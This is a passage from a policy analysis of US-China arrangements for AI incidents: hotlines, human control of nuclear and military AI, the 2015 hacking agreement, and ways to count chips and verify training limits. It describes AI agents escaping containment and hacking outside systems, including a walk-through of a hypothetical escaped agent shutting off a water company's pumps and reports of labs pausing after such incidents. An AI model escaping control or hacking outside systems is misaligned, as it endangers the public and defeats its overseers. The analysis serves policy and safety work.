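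Channels of this kind therefore tend to close when somebody challenges a core interest, which is also when an accident is most dangerous. The share of time a channel is open can thus overstate its usefulness in emergencies. Suppose a line is open nine months out of ten, but dangerous incidents are nine times as likely in a closed month as in an open one, because the quarrel that closed the line has also put ships and hackers on alert. The closed month would then have as many incidents as the nine open months combined, so the line would be available for only half of the emergencies.

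### Beijing's reasons and the reply

Chinese officials do not regard this as irresponsible. Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave one reason in 2021, when he told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that an oasis of cooperation surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too. On this view, Washington can't damage China's most important interests and expect normal cooperation on subjects it cares about.

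Another reason is that American ships and aircraft regularly operate close to China's coast, and Beijing suspects that Washington would send more of them if a hotline made each encounter safer. In June 2023 Defence Minister Li Shangfu said that the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other countries' waters. Some risk of an accident may also suit Beijing, because it makes American commanders more careful.

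Cancelling talks also lets a government show anger over Taiwan without directly hurting anyone. Its other options include sanctioning a company or holding military exercises. If Beijing gave up the option of cancelling talks, it might choose something worse.

The argument that hotlines encourage risk-taking has some force for US ships near Hainan, since Washington decides whether to send them, but it applies poorly to AI accidents. No company would let an agent escape because a hotline existed, and keeping the line closed would not make an escape less likely. A closed line would also endanger China at least as much as the United States, because the country whose system fails most needs to explain itself, and Chinese companies also build agents.

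The best of the three arguments is that talks are easy to cancel, but it applies only to meetings. Beijing could postpone a round of the AI Dialogue over an arms sale and still answer calls on the incident channel. Washington and Moscow made roughly this distinction in 1984. But a line that is formally open may still go unanswered, as the Pentagon found in 2023.

Washington has little standing to criticize, since Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the balloon and the Trump administration let the AI talks lapse when there was no crisis. Beijing's reactions also vary. It agreed to AI talks just five months after the large Taiwan arms packages of December 2025. The delayed $14 billion package is the most likely test of whether the Dialogue can survive a dispute over Taiwan. Before then, the most useful step would be for the two governments to agree in writing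 that duty officers may always send and acknowledge an alert without first seeking political approval.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou is testing AI agents, and one escapes and gets into the computers that control an Ohio water company's pumps. The pumps stop, and several towns lose water pressure. It is 9 a.m. on Saturday in Hangzhou and 8 p.m. on Friday in Washington.

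1. **The developer notices.** An engineer sees traffic going to an unfamiliar American address and has to decide whether it is a recording error or an escape. This could take days, as OpenAI's slow response in July suggests.
2. **The developer tells the government.** Managers can report the escape or shut the agent down and hope that nobody traces it. Reporting may bring punishment at home and accusations of espionage abroad, so silence is tempting.
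3. **Officials decide whether it counts.** They know that the agent reached a water company but not that pumps have stopped, because only the Americans can see that. If the rule is to report serious damage, they may wait for evidence that the other side holds.
4. **Someone authorises the warning.** The agency that understands the agent is probably not the one that may speak to Washington. If there is a dispute over Taiwan that week, the decision goes to the top and becomes political.
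5. **Beijing sends the message.** It has to include enough detail to be useful, such as the addresses the agent used, the time it got in and a way to block it. Officials may cut these details to protect the developer's secrets, and a vague message would look like an excuse.
6. **Washington checks it.** By now it is 8 a.m. on Saturday, twelve hours after the engineer's discovery. Whoever receives the message must find the right people at the cyber security agency, who must find the water company, which has already concluded that it is dealing with Volt Typhoon. They can then compare Beijing's addresses with the company's records.
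7. **Washington replies.** Officials can acknowledge the message at once or wait until they're sure what happened. Waiting feels safer, particularly if Congress might accuse them of believing Beijing too easily, but the Chinese side may interpret the delay as preparation for retaliation.

If each of the seven steps had a 90 percent chance of going well, the whole sequence would succeed only about 48 percent of the time. Raising each chance to 98 percent would bring the total to about 87 percent. These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the steps fail independently. A crisis over Taiwan would lower several of these chances at once, because managers would be more frightened, leaders less willing and Washington more suspicious.

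Some of these steps would be easy to shorten. A written definition of an incident would shorten the third, and desks staffed day and night, with regular tests like those on the Moscow line, would shorten the sixth. An agreed first reply, confirming only that the message has arrived and that officials are checking it, could go out within minutes without committing Washington to anything. The second step is harder to shorten because it depends on whether companies trust their own governments, which no agreement between Washington and Beijing can settle.

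### Experts without authority

Two of these steps fail because of what Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap". The people who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies, universities and safety groups, while officials have the power to make policy and handle a national crisis. For example, Tarun Chhabra, who helped to lead the American delegation in Geneva, later joined Anthropic. The talks then passed from diplomats and security officials to finance and trade officials, so the delegations largely lost whatever familiarity they had developed with each other.

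Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies of each country and letting a fuller crisis system develop from them. A joint technical group would also meet regularly to compare methods of testing and reporting. This is more practical than a hotline between presidents, who would need to consult experts. However, an agency contact may have the necessary knowledge but lack permission to use it. Xiao also criticises both governments. Washington wants to talk about shared risks while it adds restrictions, and Beijing has not publicly set out its own agenda, which leaves the Americans to propose most of the topics.

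Unofficial talks, known as Track 2, partly make up for this. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings have run a dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. It continued through the balloon affair and the suspension of military talks, and had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Each side has also published three reports on AI terminology, which could help two governments that can't agree on what to call the technology or what counts as an incident.

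Sun Chenghao, one of the contributors, sees these talks as a place for scholars and retired officers to work on subjects too sensitive for officials, such as which weapons besides nuclear ones should always stay under human control. One precedent is the Pugwash conferences, which brought American and Soviet scientists together from 1957. Historians give them some credit for helping to make arms control possible.

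Track 2 talks can continue when relations are bad because the participants can't commit their governments to anything. For the same reason, they can't replace an official channel. A scholar who learned of a runaway AI agent would still have to find an official willing to listen. Chinese research centres also tend to work more closely with their government than American ones do, so Americans may wonder whether they are hearing a colleague's opinion or an official position. But those close ties can also give American experts a better chance of being heard in Beijing.

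Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer opportunities to meet, and that some worry that taking part could affect their future travel or their institutions' reputations. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries as safer options.

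## Agreed limits and how to check them

The AI Dialogue and the incident channel commit the two governments only to talk. A promise about conduct requires more, because a government has to give up something it could otherwise do and then find out whether its rival has done the same. Washington and Beijing have made two such promises about military AI, and neither came with a way to check compliance.

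### Human control over nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control" over any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

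The Lima statement rules out a computer that can launch nuclear weapons by itself, and probably little else. Even the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, designed to retaliate after the country's leaders had been killed, left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker, according to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009). The Lima wording would allow a machine to draw up a list of options and give a president six minutes to choose from it, because the president would still be making the decision.

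The two presidents also didn't say what "control" means. The Pentagon distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must select and authorise each target, from one "on the loop", who can only step in to stop the machine. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* finds no agreed definitions among the nuclear powers and no active talks on how to apply or enforce the principle.

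Each government has since made a broader statement of its own. In May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, and "informing" covers some of the earlier steps that the Lima statement left out. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 called for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons to stay under human control. This covers more weapons than the American promise, but a general can be responsible for a decision without having made it.

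The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) describes the nuclear promise in nearly the same words as the American text, but leaves out that text's next sentence, in which the leaders also stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". So the two governments shared a public position on nuclear launches but not on military AI in general.

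The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) points out that the statement isn't binding. But it needs little enforcement, because few leaders want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The exception would be a government that expected a first strike to kill its leaders before they could respond.

Most of the remaining danger comes before the launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns about Pentagon plans to integrate the command systems for nuclear and conventional forces. A cyberattack aimed at conventional forces could then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal, and human control over launches would not prevent that misunderstanding.

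Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes automated "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear use, regular reports by each military on where it uses AI, and independent audits. Audits seem very unlikely because they would bring outsiders close to each country's most secret systems. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and may not be desirable. Sun would instead break nuclear operations into steps, identify the risks of each and look for limits that both sides could accept. The two governments could start that exercise without revealing how their own systems work.

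### What Bessent says the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The 2026 promise is broader and much vaguer. On November 20, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing two different rules, first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that AI must not be autonomous in "major military actions".

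Warships already carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule requiring a human to be involved in any military decision would forbid these guns, while a rule covering only major actions would allow them. Nobody has defined "major". A missile strike on an air base surely qualifies, but it's unclear whether one drone firing on one boat does, or a group of AI agents shutting down a port's computers. The last case matters most for AI conflict because AI agents are already most capable in destructive cyber operations. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers an officer who approves 400 targets in an hour, with about nine seconds to consider each.

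Beijing has not described the understanding in these terms. Xinhua's account of Xi's general call for human control of AI doesn't mention military decisions. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Xi may well have said what Bessent reports. But the understanding is weaker than the 2024 statement, even though it covers more, because an American diplomat who accused China of breaking it would have no Chinese text to cite.

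### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

An agreement about hacking is a better guide to what such promises can achieve. On September 25, 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, and set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline for complaints.

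The narrow ban still allowed spying on governments and armed forces, including operations like the theft of records on more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, which Washington had discovered that spring. Whether an intrusion broke the ban also depended on its intent. A hacker who copied the plans of a jet engine might be working for the air force or for a manufacturer, and the intrusion would look the same to the victim.

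In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and found that the monthly number had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. But FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't explain the first part of the decline.

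Several causes besides the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi could explain the decline in Chinese hacking that the security company FireEye recorded. In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and pursuing corruption, which probably made it riskier for military hackers to steal for private clients on the side. In August 2015 The Washington Post reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions, and a senior Chinese security official flew to Washington in early September to try to prevent them. Hacking may also have fallen less than FireEye's count suggested, if skilled hackers from the civilian intelligence service replaced military ones who were easier to detect. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported intrusion attempts against seven American technology and drug companies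 in the three weeks after the agreement, the first of them a day after the presidents announced it.

It seems that pressure produced most of the change and the agreement gave Beijing a dignified way to accept it. The agreement was still useful, because without some agreed standard, Chinese officials would have had to give in publicly to an American threat.

The agreement didn't last. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of it. The next month American prosecutors charged two hackers with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computers, and linked the pair to China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the charges. The ministerial dialogue had met three times under Obama and, in a new form, once under Trump. By 2018 the two countries were also in a tariff war, so Beijing had less to gain from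 good behaviour and could expect penalties anyway.

For AI, the most important feature of the 2015 agreement is how people noticed it was failing. Thousands of companies watched their own networks, and security firms compared what they found. This required no treaty inspector because each violation had a victim with a reason to look for it, but a hidden training run has no such victim.

### What the current proposals would require

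The least demanding proposal is for both governments to adopt common safety tests without exchanging the results. For example, each might use the same procedure to test whether a model can escape from a sealed computer, and keep the score to itself. Xiao lists test methods, incident reporting and risk classification among the subjects on which the two sides could converge. The experts would need to agree only on procedures, though they would have to keep some test questions private, since a thorough test of whether a model can design a pathogen is partly a set of instructions for doing so. Cheating would hardly matter, because a government that ran the tests badly would mostly deceive itself. The benefit is also small, because Washington would know that Beijing had a good test but not how Chinese models scored on it.

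Joint action against criminals and terrorists requires more of the two governments. Xiao considers it the best place to start and suggests targeting AI-assisted hacking, biological misuse, deepfakes and fraud. Neither government loses any advantage over the other when criminals are arrested, and the two already cooperate against online fraud. Xi said in Shenzhen that this cooperation had produced results.

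The two governments disagree about who is a terrorist. In 2020 the United States removed from its terrorism list a Uyghur group that Beijing blames for attacks, and American officials would hesitate to share information that might help China pursue dissidents. Open-weight models cause a deeper disagreement. Bessent wants to keep the most capable models away from terrorist groups, but Chinese companies compete by giving their models away, and no one can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A serious agreement might therefore require China to stop some releases, and it would lose customers and influence as a result.

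Xiao also proposes identifying protected categories of critical infrastructure and drawing up voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities that neither side should carry out with AI. India and Pakistan set a precedent in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992, including in years when they were close to war or had just fought. A similar list for AI could cover hospitals, drinking water and the cooling systems of nuclear power stations.

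A short list of infrastructure that hackers must not attack would be easier to keep to than a long one. The list of 16 off-limits sectors that Biden gave Vladimir Putin in 2021 covered most of the American economy. Power grids would be the hardest case, since the same lines supply homes and military bases. The two governments would also need to decide whether the ban covered preparing for an attack. American officials would want Volt Typhoon's hackers out of the listed systems, but a ban only on causing damage would let them stay as long as they did none. Such a list would share the main strength of the 2015 agreement, which is that the owners of the systems can look for intruders themselves.

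### Slowing the frontier

The most ambitious proposal is to limit how fast AI develops. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, which did not specify how the pacing would work. Both companies had paused training after their models hacked outside systems, then largely resumed it.

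The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September talks, asked the two governments to set up an emergency line, define a "genuine security threat" from AI, create a working group on pacing, declare that research on controlling AI should be public, and have the presidents issue a joint statement about loss of control. None of these five steps would slow AI development. The governments have since agreed to the emergency line and to further talks, but have not publicly taken up pacing.

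The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post by China Central Television, the state broadcaster. It wanted Washington to separate such threats from "mere technological competition". The demand is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Beijing, which could classify every chip control as competition. The broadcaster's other condition was that American rules must first bind American companies. The Center for American Progress answers that these rules mostly do. The administration has used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable models off the market for weeks, and has exempted Chinese open-weight models from its framework for reviewing new models. But that framework is secret, so Chinese officials can't confirm what it requires.

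Bessent dismissed the idea on September 8, saying "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause." In an interview with The Paper, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) ("If AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?"), Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect, agrees that others have little reason to slow down alone if one side stays unbound. But he concludes that the United States and China therefore have to agree first.

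A pacing agreement would also need something to measure. The obvious choice is the computing power used to train a model. A limit on how much research AI does by itself would address the danger more directly, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a lab was complying.

### Should sanctions wait for the talks?

The obvious objection to Xiao's idea of holding back new sanctions just before a dialogue is that it would give Beijing a veto over American policy. If officials met every two months and Washington held back for 30 days before each meeting, it could not introduce new measures for half the year. Beijing could extend the pause by asking for more meetings or delaying one that was due. Chinese companies that expected to be sanctioned would also have a month to stock up.

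The record gives some support to both sides. In 2015 the threat of sanctions before Xi's visit helped win the cyber agreement, so a ban on threats would have removed the American leverage. But Obama held back the sanctions themselves, and imposing them that week might have wrecked the visit. In 2026 Washington published its distillation advisory two weeks before Xi came to the White House, and the incident channel survived.

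A narrower version would avoid most of the veto. Both governments could promise a quiet period of about a week, tied to a preset date, with an exception for emergencies. It would have to cover Chinese mineral controls as well as American chip rules. If Beijing moved the meeting, the quiet period would still end on the original date.

### Counting chips

An agreement to limit AI training would need inspectors to work out how many advanced chips each country has, where the chips are, and what they are being used for.

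AI chips are easiest to count at the factory, because the records of TSMC and the few companies that supply fast memory give a good estimate of world production. The count becomes less accurate once the chips are sold. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chips made in China are also hard to count. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, where they would learn what share of the chips on each wafer work. American officials would want that figure because they could use it to judge how well their export controls are working.

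A chip can also help to verify its own location. A trusted server sends it a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip, so they would be unlikely to welcome a system designed only by Americans.

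How many missing chips would matter depends on the limit. Suppose an agreement forbids any training run above 10²⁶ operations. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. The time a hidden cluster needs to reach the limit is

*time = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)*

Training the model would take nearly eight years with 1,000 chips, about 290 days with 10,000, and about a month with 100,000. Inspectors could therefore ignore small discrepancies, but if they missed as many chips as were estimated to have been smuggled in 2024, a government could defeat the agreement by gathering those chips in one place. The number of chips inspectors could safely miss would also shrink over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had been halving the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.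 At that rate, eight months later, 10,000 chips could train an equally capable model in only about 145 days. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit to restrict the same level of capability.

### Looking inside data centres

Satellites can find large data centres, and infrared images show whether a site is running. A cluster of 100,000 H200 chips, including its cooling and other equipment, draws about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. A cluster of 10,000 draws about 14 megawatts, as much as many ordinary factories.

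Power meters can sometimes reveal the kind of work too. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, so power demand rises and falls in a regular pattern. Serving customers produces a more even load. An operator can hide the pattern with batteries, or by giving the chips useless work during the pauses. Newer training methods also have models practise by generating huge numbers of answers. This work looks much like serving customers and can be spread over several sites.

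Inspectors can count a data centre's chips and examine the cables between them for signs of training, which usually needs much faster connections than running a model for customers does. Arms control offers a precedent for protecting secrets during such visits. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors outside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk could X-ray large containers to check that a permitted missile was not a banned one. Even so, inspections would reveal a data centre's layout, suppliers and weak points, and where governments threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, that information would help them choose targets.

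The hardest step is to check what the chips computed. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole run. The inspectors would repeat a few randomly chosen parts of it and check that the fingerprints matched. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a cheater used 1 percent of the chips for a hidden run, the chance that 300 random checks would all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

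This would work only on chips that the inspectors knew about, and no government uses it yet. Repeating part of a run also requires the training data and the developer's methods, which OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese companies of trying to obtain. The two governments could run the checks on computers in a sealed building and release only a pass or fail result. But they would first have to build computers that neither suspected the other of tampering with, and the quarrels over Claude Code and the H20 suggest that would be hard.

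| Method | Readiness in December 2026 | What it exposes | Main way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Rough estimates now | Sales, and how well Chinese factories work | Smuggling, undeclared factories |
| Satellites and power use | Works now for large sites | Size and timing of projects | Many small sites, smoothed demand |
| Visits to data centres | Possible once both governments consent | Layout, suppliers, weak points | Undeclared sites |
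| Checking training runs | Research stage | Data and training methods | Undeclared chips |

Washington and Beijing could detect a very large secret AI project with tools they already have, mostly without each other's permission. They couldn't yet confirm that a known data centre was obeying a rule. They could therefore check a limit on building enormous new sites, but not one on how AI companies use existing sites.

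### Whether they would sign and cheat

Supporters of an agreement argue that it doesn't need trust, because neither government wants to lose control of AI. The clearest Chinese statement of that fear is Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published on November 16, 2026, in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with what people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk in any Chinese outlet of such authority.

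The essay's remedy is much milder than its diagnosis. Qing blames export controls and exclusive clubs for a decline in trust between the great powers, which has held up work on military AI and joint risk assessment. Qing therefore proposes that the two sides begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Such projects might build some trust, but they would do nothing about an AI that had escaped. The essay doesn't call for slowing down either, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers think it reflects only the journal's view, not a change of policy. In contrast to the essay, China rejected American warnings of catastrophe as "fearmongering" in September, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), which describes a government more worried that people will use AI to tear society apart.

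Even a government that sincerely fears an AI disaster might not restrain its own projects. The Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese leaders think their own labs are under control and expect the disaster to come from an American company in a hurry. Many American officials probably think the reverse. If each government sees the other as the danger, both could gladly sign a limit and still regard their own secret projects as harmless.

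A simple calculation shows how much this belief matters. Suppose a government would gain 4 from cheating successfully and lose 4 if caught. If the chance of detection is *d*, the expected value of cheating is 4(1 − *d*) − 4*d*, which is positive when *d* is below 50 percent. Now suppose the government also sees a 10 percent chance that its secret project will escape control, with a loss of 20 if it does. That lowers the expected value of cheating by 2, so cheating is worthwhile only when *d* is below 25 percent. If the government instead puts the risk of escape at 1 percent, it will cheat unless *d* is at least 47.5 percent.

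Inspectors with a 5 percent chance of finding a secret project in any month would have about a 40 percent chance of finding it within ten months. In this example, those odds would deter the frightened government but not the confident one. Evidence that convinced officials their own labs could lose control might therefore help an agreement as much as better inspection would. In the Center for American Progress paper, Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown's CSET, calls the Hugging Face attack the most visceral evidence so far of what losing control could look like. The think tank wants American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the attack and take questions.

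Each side can cite the other's record as a reason for distrust. By the American account, China stopped keeping the 2015 agreement within about three years. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Chinese officials could also reasonably ask whether an American court would uphold a president's promise to slow American companies. These records are a good argument against an agreement in which one side must go first and give up something it can't recover. They are a weaker argument against an agreement that lets both sides resume within weeks, because a side that is cheated would lose only a few weeks of progress.

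One of the Center for American Progress's requests, that labs publish their research on controlling AI, needs no checking. The think tank argues that the United States could benefit even if only American labs published, because Chinese developers might build the methods into models used around the world. Miailhe warns that research into how models work may first serve to make them more capable, so a paper published for safety could also help a rival catch up.
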